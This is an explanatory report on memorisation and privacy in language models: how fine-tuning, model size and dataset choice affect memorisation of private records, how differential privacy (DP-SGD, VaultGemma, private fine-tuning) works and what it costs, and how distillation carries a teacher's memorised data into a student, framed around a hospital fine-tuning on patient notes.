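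In one test, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues added an invented patient identifier to each of a set of published medical cases, then trained models to give the diagnosis from the case and the identifier. They then supplied only the identifier, so a model could do well only if it had memorised which patient had which disease. They scored how well an attacker could tell these diagnoses from ones the model had never seen, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

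Larger models memorised more in this test. With 20 cases, the score rose from about 0.3 for a 70-million-parameter model to about 0.8 for models with 410 million or more. With 2,000 cases, the score stayed low up to 410 million parameters and rose only at 1 billion. The 20-case result is rough because chance alone could produce a score of 0.26 with so few diagnoses.

Their results on student essays depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. When every model used the same rate, the 1-billion-parameter model memorised the most. But the largest model memorised less than the 70-million-parameter model when it used a tenth of the smaller models' rate. Developers often lower the rate for larger models, so in a comparison of models as people normally train them, larger size could seem to reduce memorisation when the lower rate was the cause.

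A third test used invented job applications, each with a reference number that the model had to produce. Models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters had similar scores, about 0.25 when training stopped early and 0.55 when it continued. Size mostly affected how fast the models memorised. This may not hold for pretraining, where Eichin and colleagues found evidence against the common view that larger models memorise faster.

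Borkar and colleagues used the standard 50-token test on Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on a million sequences in a single pass, at the same learning rate, and left out any sequence the model could reproduce before fine-tuning. The memorised share m followed a power law in the number of parameters N, m ∝ Nᵇ. If b is 0.43, for example, a model with ten times the parameters has a memorised share about 2.7 times as large (10^0.43).

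| Fine-tuning data | Exponent b (95% interval) | Effect of ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 0.43 (0.15 to 0.72) | 2.7 times as much |
| Conversations with chatbots | 0.39 (0.15 to 0.63) | 2.5 times as much |
| Web text | 0.83 (0.74 to 0.92) | 6.8 times as much |

The power law fitted all three datasets better than Carlini and colleagues' log-linear relationship. However, the intervals for code and conversations are wide because there were only five model sizes, and the researchers trained the two largest models only once on each dataset. Every model used the same learning rate, so the result is compatible with what Ustaomeroglu and colleagues saw on the essays, but it doesn't show what happens when a developer tunes the rate for each size.

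The choice of dataset affected memorisation much more than model size did. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned one 1.4-billion-parameter model separately on six datasets. It memorised 0.015% of the web text and 4.59% of a collection of company emails, a 300-fold difference. Increasing model size from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters would, by their fitted scaling laws, increase memorisation about 4-fold for code or conversations and 16-fold for web text.

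### Why specialised models are more exposed

Specialised models are often trained on the kind of data that models memorise most. This data tends to come from one organisation, so there is less of it, and it contains many near-copies of the same forms and phrases. In tests by Borkar and colleagues, sequences that a model memorised shared more wording with the rest of the fine-tuning data than similar sequences it did not memorise. The researchers suspect that the many shared headers, disclaimers and forwarded messages affect the results for the emails. Hospital notes have similar templates.

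Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found more memorisation with smaller datasets in every test they ran. In one experiment, they trained a model on job applications containing secret codes, continuing well past the best stopping point. With 20 applicants, the model assigned the correct code about 5,500 times the probability that a similar model that hadn't seen it did, compared with 2.7 times for 2,198 applicants.

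*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on clinical records increased word-for-word memorisation in two 8-billion-parameter models, a general-purpose Llama model and one that had already received medical training. The earlier training did not prevent the second model from memorising the new records.

For the hospital, these results mean that the choice to fine-tune matters more for privacy than model size. A small model that hasn't been fine-tuned contains none of the notes, and neither does the hosted frontier model. If the hospital fine-tuned both on the same notes with the same settings, the small one would probably memorise somewhat less, but training it for more passes or at a higher learning rate could easily remove that advantage.

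### How to reduce memorisation

Developers can reduce memorisation by removing repeated text before training. Carlini and colleagues compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on original and deduplicated web text. Deduplication reduced memorisation from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages that occurred fewer than 35 times. It didn't help with passages that occurred more than about 100 times, probably because the filter missed slightly different copies. A hospital deduplicating its records would have the same problem with paragraphs that doctors copy and then edit.

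Careful data preparation may affect memorisation more than a very large difference in model size does. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model, which was trained on deduplicated data overlapping with the Pile, memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo did. But OPT's developers had also removed some of the Pile and added other sources, so Carlini and colleagues couldn't tell whether the careful preparation or the different data was responsible.

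Stopping training earlier also reduces memorisation. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that memorisation kept rising until models had trained for roughly ten times as long as was useful. They recommend stopping when performance on unseen examples is best, using the lowest learning rate that works, and pooling as much data as possible. None of these steps eliminated memorisation in their tests.

Early stopping protects unusual records least. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues hid 20 unguessable numbers among 2,000 job applications, and the model memorised the numbers much more strongly than when it trained on those 20 examples alone. The ordinary applications kept improving the model's overall performance, so training continued, and each extra pass exposed the model to the numbers again. In a hospital's data, the records of a few patients with a rare disease could be memorised in the same way.

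A developer can also try to predict which passages a model will memorise. Borkar and colleagues built a classifier that uses how well the original model already predicts a passage and how much it would learn from a single training step on that passage. They removed the riskiest 10% of the data and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest. Memorisation fell from 3.72% to 1.87% for code and almost disappeared for web text, with little loss of general ability. Removing a random 10% made hardly any difference. The classifier needs labels from one earlier fine-tuning run, but a run on a small model can help predict what a larger one will memorise.

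TRAP, the method after which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues named their paper, changes the training itself. It has three steps:

1. Split the records into two halves and train a reference model on one of them.
2. Train the final model on the other half, and compare the probability that each model gives to every token.
3. Penalise the final model wherever its probability is higher than the reference model's by more than a set amount.

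Both models can learn how doctors usually describe pneumonia, so the penalty has little effect on that knowledge. Only the final model was trained on a particular patient's phone number, so the penalty discourages that model from predicting the number confidently. TRAP reduced the measured memorisation to nearly that of an untrained model, with little loss of performance. However, the final model learns from only half the records, and the researchers did not test the method against attackers who adapt to it.

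TRAP also lacks a mathematical guarantee, which differential privacy provides. Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy, showed no detectable memorisation in a 50-token test. But when Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models with differential privacy, the settings that stopped memorisation also removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

### What the tests miss

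An extraction test can miss memorised text if it gives the model too short an opening from the passage. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages from a 50-token opening and 65% from a 450-token opening. An outsider is unlikely to have that much of the text, but a former employee with a partial copy of the record might.

The requirement for an exact match causes further errors. A single different token fails the test, and Eichin and colleagues couldn't reproduce 10% to 20% of the passages that earlier researchers listed as memorised by Pythia, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. The test also misses short secrets. In the medical cases that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used, the typical diagnosis was only six tokens long, so a model could reveal it without reproducing 50 tokens of the record.

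The test can also overstate memorisation by counting text that any good model could predict. Morris and colleagues removed every duplicate from their data and found that, with a large enough training set, models completed passages from that set no more often than passages they hadn't seen, so all the successful completions came from generalisation.

Membership inference can detect records that extraction misses. In some of Morris and colleagues' tests, it scored 0.97 when extraction recovered nothing. They also predict that a basic version of the attack will fail on the average passage in most modern pretraining sets, because the sets are so large. Even when the attack fails on average, some people can be at high risk. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite an audit of medical imaging models in which the attack barely beat chance overall but identified some patients almost perfectly. Those patients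 came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

A hospital should therefore test the sensitive details themselves, such as names and diagnoses, and look at the worst-affected patients as well as the average. It can leave some patients' notes out of training and check whether the model gives higher probabilities to the details of patients whose notes it was trained on. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues recommend using more than one measure and comparing the results with those of an untrained model. A good result applies only to the attacks that the hospital tried.

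## Does differential privacy cost small models less?

Training a model from scratch with differential privacy reduces accuracy less for a small model than for a large one. In fine-tuning, the larger model often loses less accuracy, because it has already learned more in pretraining and has less to learn from the private records. A hospital that wants a privacy guarantee for its patients' notes would almost certainly fine-tune an existing model, so small models' advantage in training from scratch may not help it.

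### What the guarantee promises

Deduplication, early stopping and TRAP reduce the memorisation that researchers can measure, but a better attack might still recover something. Differential privacy limits every attack, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that D contains one extra record, such as a patient's note. A randomised training method A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set O of possible trained models,

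Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. O could be all the models that correctly complete a particular patient's phone number. Suppose training without the note produces such a model one time in a million. If ε is 2, training with the note can do so at most about 7.4 times in a million, plus δ, because e² is about 7.4.

The term δ allows for rare failures and has to be tiny. A method that published one random record out of a million in full would satisfy the definition with a δ of about one in a million. Researchers therefore usually set δ at or below roughly one divided by the number of records.

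The definition also limits membership inference. An attacker who wrongly flags 1% of the people whose records were not in the training data can correctly flag at most e^ε times 1%, plus δ, of the people whose records were. A matching limit applies to the members the attacker misses. Together, these limits cap the attack's overall score, where 0.5 again means guessing. Ignoring δ, the cap is e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε).

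| ε | e^ε | Most members an attacker can catch with 1% false alarms | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.88 |
| 8 | 2,981 | more than 99.9% | more than 0.999 |

Researchers often use an ε of 8, which by itself guarantees almost no protection against the strongest conceivable attacker. Real attackers usually do worse than the theoretical limit, so researchers also test models with actual attacks.

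The guarantee covers whatever the developer counts as one record. If a hospital counts each note as a record and sets ε to 2, a patient with five notes gets a weaker guarantee, with an ε of 10. Including that patient's notes could then make a given output up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely. Counting all of a patient's notes as one record would give the patient the ε of 2, but the hospital would have fewer records to train on.

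### How private training works

Most private training uses a method called DP-SGD, though another approach trains a student model on the noisy votes of several teachers. Ordinary training takes the data in batches. For each batch it calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that says how to change the parameters to improve the model's predictions. DP-SGD alters the procedure as follows:

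1. Draw a batch at random, so that each record has the same small chance of being in it.
2. Calculate a separate gradient gᵢ for each record.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C. This step is called clipping.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise to every number in the total, and divide by the batch size B.
5. Update the model with the result and repeat.

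In symbols, the gradient that updates the model is

g̃ = (1/B) × [ Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + N(0, σ²C²I) ]

where ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of a record's gradient and σ, the noise multiplier, sets how strong the noise is. Clipping is necessary because an unusual record can have a very large gradient. If the limit is 1 and a rare disease produces a gradient of length 50, clipping divides it by 50. No patient can then move the total by more than 1, and the noise hides a change of that size.

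Software called a privacy accountant adds up how much each update could reveal and reports the final ε and δ. The guarantee holds whatever anyone later does with the finished model, provided they don't go back to the private data. The hospital could answer a million queries with the model without using any more of its privacy budget.

The reported ε is sometimes too low. Developers usually calculate it as if every batch were a fresh random draw, but most training software shuffles the records once and works through them in order. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) points out this mismatch, and earlier research found that shuffling gives weaker provable privacy than random draws.

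Ertan and van Dijk also proved that the worst-case guarantee means little if the noise multiplier, σ, is too small. For one pass over shuffled data with T updates, σ must be at least 1/√(2 ln T), which is 0.33 for 100 updates and still 0.19 for a million. With 100 updates and less noise than this, an attacker who saw every update could identify at least 72% of members while wrongly flagging 28% of non-members. The hospital would release only the finished model, which reveals less than the full set of updates. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so the minimum multiplier is the same for small and large models, although size affects how much the noise damages the model.

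### Why noise grows with size

DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains. Each of the d numbers in the averaged gradient receives noise with a standard deviation of σC/B. By Pythagoras's theorem, the length of the whole noise vector is about

σC√d / B

so it grows with the square root of the parameter count. The averaged gradient doesn't grow in the same way, because clipping keeps it at length C or below.

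Google's 1-billion-parameter VaultGemma used a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an average batch of 517,989 sequences. With a clipping limit of 1, each parameter received noise of about 1.2 millionths, but across a billion parameters the combined noise had a length of about 0.04. The table shows how the noise would change with ten times as many parameters, or with a batch 100 times smaller.

| Parameters | Noise length, batch of 517,989 | Noise length, batch of 5,180 |
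|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.04 | 3.8 |
| 10 billion | 0.12 | 11.9 |

The right-hand column somewhat overstates the harm because it keeps the multiplier fixed. With smaller batches and the same number of updates, each record is used less often, so a smaller multiplier would give the same ε. Training can also work when the noise is larger than the gradient, because random noise partly cancels out over many updates while the useful part of the gradient keeps pointing in a similar direction.

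Large batches are the main remedy, but increasing either batch size or model size takes more computation. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × batch size × sequence length × updates operations. If computation, sequence length and the number of updates stay fixed, a model ten times larger must use a batch ten times smaller. At a fixed noise multiplier, the noise vector is then about 32 times as long, because the extra parameters lengthen it by a factor of √10 and the smaller batch by a factor of 10.

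### Private pretraining favours small models

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, measured this trade-off at Google. They trained seven sizes of BERT, a model that fills in hidden words in a text, from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They kept the batch size at 1,024 and tried 18 levels of noise. Using privacy accounting, they could then calculate which combinations of ε, dataset size and larger batch size would produce each noise level, and so predict the results of many private training runs without carrying them out.

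With 10²² training operations, the best private model had about 10⁸ parameters. Under earlier scaling laws, the best size without privacy is about 100 times larger, at 10¹⁰. The private model should train on far more text. The usual recommendation without privacy is about 20 tokens per parameter, but McKenna and colleagues found good results with 1,000 to 100,000 for an ε between 1 and 10.

Extra computation also stops helping at some point. With records from 100 million people and an ε of 1, the predictions stopped improving at about 10²⁰ operations and 114 million parameters. To improve them further, a developer needs data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a 1-billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. Non-private training can keep improving with larger models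 and more computation far beyond this scale, so the performance lost to privacy grows as developers approach the frontier.

The best model size is less exact than these figures suggest, because many combinations of model size, batch size and training time came within 1% of the best result. The experiments covered only masked-word prediction, whereas chatbots predict the next word. Using a fixed batch size of 1,024 may also have understated the benefit of larger batches. The researchers left fine-tuning to future work.

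### What VaultGemma gained and lost

In the technical report *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) tested the laws on next-word prediction at a larger size. They adapted the method, used it to choose the training settings, and found that it had predicted the final loss to within 1%. They trained VaultGemma with 100,000 updates on sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 53 trillion tokens counting repeats, or 53,000 per parameter. They also drew batches at random, which avoids most of the mismatch that Ertan and van Dijk describe.

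The guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion for each sequence. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence. It can learn a fact that appears in many. Someone's address on a single web page is therefore well protected, but an address copied across hundreds of pages may not be.

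Repeated documents weaken the protection too. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For a short document repeated seven times, the combined ε could be as high as 14, which would allow the document's inclusion to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user would be better where developers know which data belongs to whom. A hospital knows this, but a developer using web pages generally doesn't.

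The test that detected no memorisation in VaultGemma covered about a million training passages and counted near-copies too. Every ordinary Gemma model that Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compared had memorised some of its data. But VaultGemma also scored much lower on standard tests:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
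| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |

Differential privacy probably didn't cause the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe, while VaultGemma used Gemma 2's recipe. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

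No developer appears to have released a larger language model pretrained with differential privacy since VaultGemma. Sinha (2026) still used VaultGemma in a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, to show that the technique works at production scale. Nobody has therefore published a matched pair of models, such as one with 1 billion parameters and one with 10 billion, that would directly show how much more performance the larger one loses to privacy. The evidence for small models comes from the scaling laws, which fit a single model of one billion parameters very well.

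### Why fine-tuning can favour larger models

Private fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned grammar, general knowledge and much of the task from data without privacy protection, so the noise affects only the last stage of learning. In 2021, Li et al. and Yu et al. separately reported that larger pretrained models did better than smaller ones after private fine-tuning. Yu et al. also found that the larger models lost less of their accuracy.

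More recent results also show larger models ending up more accurate. In *DP-SelFT*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of the RoBERTa language model with an ε of 5 and only 1,024 training records. The task, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so random guesses are right about a third of the time.

| Model | Approximate parameters | Accuracy, all parameters trained | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, selected layers trained |
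|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | 82 million | 57.5% | 53.7% | 59.8% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 125 million | 71.0% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 77.7% | 79.8% | 79.7% |

The largest model was the most accurate with every method, even when the researchers trained all its parameters and so added the most noise. But they didn't report how accurate these models were on the same data without differential privacy. Larger models are usually more accurate without it too, so we can't tell from these figures how much accuracy each model lost to the noise.

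Size is also a poor guide when the models come from different families. OPT-350M has about as many parameters as RoBERTa-Large, but it reached only 47.5% on the same task when Sha and colleagues trained all its parameters at the same ε. A hospital would learn more from testing a few models than from comparing parameter counts.

### Training fewer parameters

LoRA, one of the methods in the table, freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. DP-SGD adds noise only for the parameters it trains, so LoRA reduces the overall magnitude of the noise. A typical LoRA setup for a 1-billion-parameter model trains about 1 million parameters, which cuts that magnitude by a factor of about 32 (√1,000). A large model trained with LoRA can therefore receive less noise than a small model trained in full.

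Training too few parameters can prevent the model from learning the task. LoRA helped RoBERTa-Large but made DistilRoBERTa less accurate, and it lowered OPT-350M from 47.5% to 36.1%. DP-SelFT tries to find a compromise by choosing which layers to train:

1. A hosted frontier model writes generic examples from a prompt such as "write a movie review", without seeing any private data.
2. Each private record votes for the example most like it, and the software adds noise to the vote counts. The examples with the most votes form a practice set.
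3. The software tries out different sets of layers on the practice set, with the most harmful noise of the expected strength.
4. It trains the best set of layers on the private records with DP-SGD.

Choosing the layers uses only 0.3 of a total ε of 5. The gains were modest, at about 2 percentage points over training all of RoBERTa-Large, or 2.8 when the researchers combined the method with LoRA. Sha and colleagues still describe the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning as substantial.

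They also argue that larger models are harder to fine-tune privately, because the useful changes are spread over more parameters and noise can damage what the model has already learned. Their analysis of a single update includes a harm term proportional to dσ²C², where d is the number of trained parameters. This term is based on the assumption that noise in every direction could be as harmful as noise in the most sensitive one. If most directions hardly affect the model's behaviour, a large d does much less harm than the formula implies.

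### A few directions may be enough

A common explanation for why private fine-tuning works is that most of the directions in which a model's parameters can move matter little. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on RoBERTa-Base in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*. They recorded how the model's 125 million parameters moved during a short training run, then used singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the main directions in data, to pick out 32 or 64 directions. When they trained without differential privacy, a model restricted to directions found during one pass over the data came within about 1 percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning on all four tasks tested.

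Private training can then use only those 32 directions. It projects each record's gradient onto them, clips the result, adds noise to the 32 numbers and converts them back into a change to all 125 million parameters. The noise has length σC√k/B, where k is the number of directions, so it no longer depends on the parameter count. With the same multiplier σ, clipping limit C and batch size B, it is about 2,000 times shorter than noise added to every parameter. If a larger model needs no more directions than a small one, it can keep its better starting knowledge without receiving more noise.

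The difficulty is finding the directions without using the private records. The table shows accuracies at an ε of 4 on MNLI and on SST-2, a benchmark for classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

| Training method | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 95.1% | 87.8% |
| Private, all parameters | 75.9% | 33.5% |
| Private, LoRA | 88.8% | 43.3% |
| Private, chosen directions | 93.2% | 86.8% |
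| Private, with the directions also found privately | 78.9% | 35.8% |

Private training in well-chosen directions lowered accuracy on MNLI by only 1 percentage point. But when the researchers also used DP-SGD to find the directions and counted that towards the total ε, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. They therefore recommend finding directions on public data from a related task. Using directions from another set of film reviews, the model reached 90.1% on SST-2. This is encouraging, but two sets of film reviews are more alike than published medical cases and a hospital's own notes.

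The low figures for training all parameters partly reflect poor settings. Zheng and colleagues got 33.5% on MNLI with RoBERTa-Base, while Sha and colleagues got 71.0% with the same model, a slightly looser privacy budget and only 1,024 records. Zheng and colleagues used batches of 32, which is very small for private training. A badly tuned baseline can make privacy seem to reduce accuracy much more than it has to. The experiments also used only one model size, so they support the idea of a few important directions but don't show that larger models benefit more from it.

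### Private fine-tuning in practice

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, tested private fine-tuning on Mellum, a 4-billion-parameter model specialised for code completion (Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues, 2026, *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*). It used LoRA to train the model on the company's internal code, with and without differential privacy. A membership attack scored 0.90 against the ordinary version and 0.61 against the private one. On three measures of quality, the private version kept between 70% and 92% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning.

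The ε was about 30, so the formal guarantee is practically empty, because e³⁰ is about 10 trillion. The lower attack score might still show useful protection, but the private model also trained on only 80,000 examples, compared with 8 million for the ordinary model. Without an ordinary model trained on the same 80,000, it is unclear how much of the lower score came from the noise and how much from the shorter training.

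A hospital would have even less data. Suppose it privately fine-tunes a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 notes in batches of 500, with VaultGemma's noise multiplier and a clipping limit of 1. Training every parameter would give a noise length of about 67. LoRA with 3 million parameters would reduce it to about 2, still far above VaultGemma's 0.04. The hospital could use larger batches, but only up to 10,000 notes. Near that size, each note would be used in nearly every update, so the same privacy guarantee would require a higher noise multiplier.

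The hospital also can't use a hosted frontier model for this. DP-SGD needs a gradient for every record, and Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* that the interfaces of closed models such as GPT-4 and Gemini don't support it. The hospital therefore has to choose among open-weight models that it can afford to train. Memory limits that choice further, because simple versions of DP-SGD store a separate gradient for every note they process at once, and each gradient takes up as much memory as the model's weights, or 6 gigabytes for a 3-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues (2021) introduced a way to clip gradients without storing each one.

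### The same epsilon can leak different amounts

Marek and colleagues also tested how much privately fine-tuned models leak in practice. They fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on six datasets with four methods, then ran a strong membership attack. Some datasets came from the same sources as Pythia's pretraining data, and others, such as German Wikipedia, were quite different. The table gives the average attack scores at an ε of 8.

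| Fine-tuning method | Data similar to the pretraining data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Last layer only | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.90 | 0.63 |

Prefix tuning leaves the model unchanged and trains a set of numbers that the model processes before each input. It leaked far more on familiar data than on unfamiliar data. Marek and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning data resembling the pretraining data is at greater risk even when the two don't overlap. If so, a model already trained on medical text could leak more about a hospital's notes than a general one would at the same ε. But the average leakage scores were close, at 0.78 for familiar data and 0.73 for unfamiliar data, and training only the last layer leaked more on unfamiliar data. LoRA had fairly low scores on both, so it may help with privacy as well as accuracy.

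The attacker in this test could compare the target with a second model, fine-tuned in the same way from the same original on similar data. When the attacker had only the original Pythia to compare with, the average scores fell to 0.55 and 0.51, close to guessing. Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune a copy, so the stronger attack is realistic if the attacker can also get similar records. Similar hospital notes would be hard for an outsider to get, but easier for someone at another hospital.

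Marek and colleagues recommend an ε below 0.1 for strong protection. In their own results at 0.1, however, the attack scored 0.64 on average for similar data and 0.61 for different data, even though the definition of differential privacy caps the score at about 0.52. Small samples or differences between the texts inside and outside the training set could explain some of the excess. The training may also have failed to provide the intended guarantee. The scores at an ε of 8 are consistent with the definition, which allows almost perfect attacks at that level.

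The tests show that a hospital can't judge its protection from ε alone, because the fine-tuning method changed the attack score by up to 0.24 on the same kind of data. They don't establish whether larger models leak more at the same ε.

### Privacy and factual errors

Differential privacy can also make a model less truthful. It limits what a model can learn from any single record, and Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that a private model often makes up false facts instead of just omitting rare ones.

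The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on some of the same topics. Software split each generated article into claims and checked them against the real Wikipedia article. For AI topics that were mostly absent from GPT-J's pretraining data, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after differentially private fine-tuning with an ε of 16 and 31.6% with an ε of 8. Without any fine-tuning, 32.9% were correct. The drop at an ε of 16 could have been chance, but human reviewers also found more unsupported claims in that model's articles.

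Standard tests can miss a loss of factual accuracy. The private models often predicted the text of the articles better than the ordinary model did, yet stated fewer correct facts. A hospital could therefore see good results during training and still get letters with more mistakes.

VaultGemma had the same weakness. On science topics, 39.5% of its claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 of the same size. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, whose training data predates the articles. Gemma 2, which was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma, scored 50.3%, but the version tested had twice as many parameters.

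Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, to find out how often a model must see a fact to learn it. Without noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. With an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. With an ε of 13 or less, the model failed to learn facts that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. A model that started with random parameters needed more repetition than the pretrained one. The test used a small model and only five facts at each frequency, so the exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere.

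These results fit the difference between pretraining and fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant change in the knowledge GPT-J had gained in pretraining, so private fine-tuning seems to preserve existing knowledge while making new facts hard to add. A larger pretrained model has more knowledge to preserve. For the hospital, private fine-tuning might teach a model the layout and tone of a discharge letter but would be a poor way to teach it a new drug protocol. The model could instead look up the protocol in a document, as Hokkaido University Hospital's model does.

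### The unprotected pretraining data

Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2024 that calling such a model private can mislead people, since its pretraining data may contain personal information. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues cite this argument as a reason for building VaultGemma. They add that private fine-tuning doesn't erase what a model has already memorised, and that open-weight models are especially exposed because attackers can examine the parameters directly.

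There is some evidence that private fine-tuning leaves a model able to reproduce most of the text it memorised in pretraining. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia privately on other data, then tested whether it could still reproduce passages it had memorised in pretraining. With most methods, it usually still reproduced more than 460 of them. Prefix tuning with an ε of 0.1 gave the lowest number, about 430, which was still most of the passages.

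The objection also casts doubt on some of the good results for fine-tuning with differential privacy. Researchers often test it on public film reviews and Wikipedia text, which the pretraining data may already include or closely resemble. A model that has seen similar text has little to learn from the "private" records, so the noise appears to reduce performance less than it would with real clinical notes. Ramesh and colleagues avoided this problem by using articles written after GPT-J's training data ended, and found a clear drop in performance.

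Supporters of private fine-tuning can reply that the guarantee still does what the hospital needs. It limits the difference between models trained with and without a patient's note, starting from the same pretrained model. Whatever that model memorised from the web was there before the hospital downloaded it, and ε limits how much fine-tuning can add. Google now describes the aim in these limited terms, with Sinha defining the threat as the extraction of a specific fine-tuning dataset. The reply works as long as the hospital's notes weren't in the pretraining data, but private fine-tuning doesn't protect the people whose information was.

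A hospital could fine-tune VaultGemma with differential privacy to get privacy guarantees for both the web text the model was trained on and the hospital's own notes. But it would be starting with a model that answers 11% of trivia questions correctly.

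## Does distillation leave the teacher's private data behind?

Distillation keeps most of the text that a large model has memorised out of the smaller model, but attackers can often still infer which records the large model learned from. A hospital that finds differential privacy impractical might instead fine-tune a large "teacher" on patient notes, train a small "student" to imitate it, and release only the student. Much of the privacy benefit comes from this training method rather than from the student's size. Unlike differential privacy, ordinary distillation gives no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

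### What a student learns from

In soft distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. In hard distillation, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it as ordinary data. Hosted frontier models generally don't provide the full probabilities, so their customers have to use hard distillation.

Suppose a note begins "The doctor prescribed" and the teacher considers only three continuations.

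| Next word | Teacher's probability | Soft target at temperature 2 | Hard target |
|---|---|---|---|
| amoxicillin | 90.7% | 70% | 100% |
| penicillin | 7.4% | 20% | 0% |
| ibuprofen | 1.9% | 10% | 0% |

The temperature, T, flattens the probabilities so that the student learns more from the less likely words. If zᵢ is the teacher's raw score for word i, the soft target is

Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

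Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities Q are from the teacher's:

loss = T² × Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ)

If the student's probabilities at temperature 2 are 50%, 30% and 20%, the sum is about 0.085 and the loss is 0.34. The loss is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

Suppose this patient's note says ibuprofen. Ordinary fine-tuning would push the small model towards giving ibuprofen a probability of 100%, which encourages it to memorise an unusual fact about one patient. Soft distillation would push it only towards 10%, and hard distillation would push it towards amoxicillin. This protection disappears if the teacher has memorised the note, because the teacher would then give ibuprofen a probability near 100% and both methods would pass that on.

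### How much memorised text gets through

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher on a million passages of web text, then used soft distillation to train a 1.4-billion-parameter student on the same passages. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the 1.4-billion-parameter model without distillation. They then ran the standard 50-token extraction test on all three models.

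| Models and training text | Teacher | Small model, ordinary fine-tuning | Small model, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, web text | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Pythia, Wikipedia | 1.75% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| OLMo-2, web text | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| Qwen-3, web text | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% |

The two small models in each row are the same size and started from the same pretrained weights, so size can't explain why the distilled one memorised less. The student's smaller size therefore explains at most part of the drop from teacher to student. Although it memorised less, the main Pythia student predicted unseen text slightly better than the ordinary small model did.

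Borkar and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning forces a small model to memorise passages it can't predict well. On such passages, the ordinary model gave the correct tokens high probabilities even though it was otherwise uncertain, while the student stayed uncertain. Of the 706 passages the Pythia student memorised, 676 were easy ones that the teacher and the ordinary small model had also memorised.

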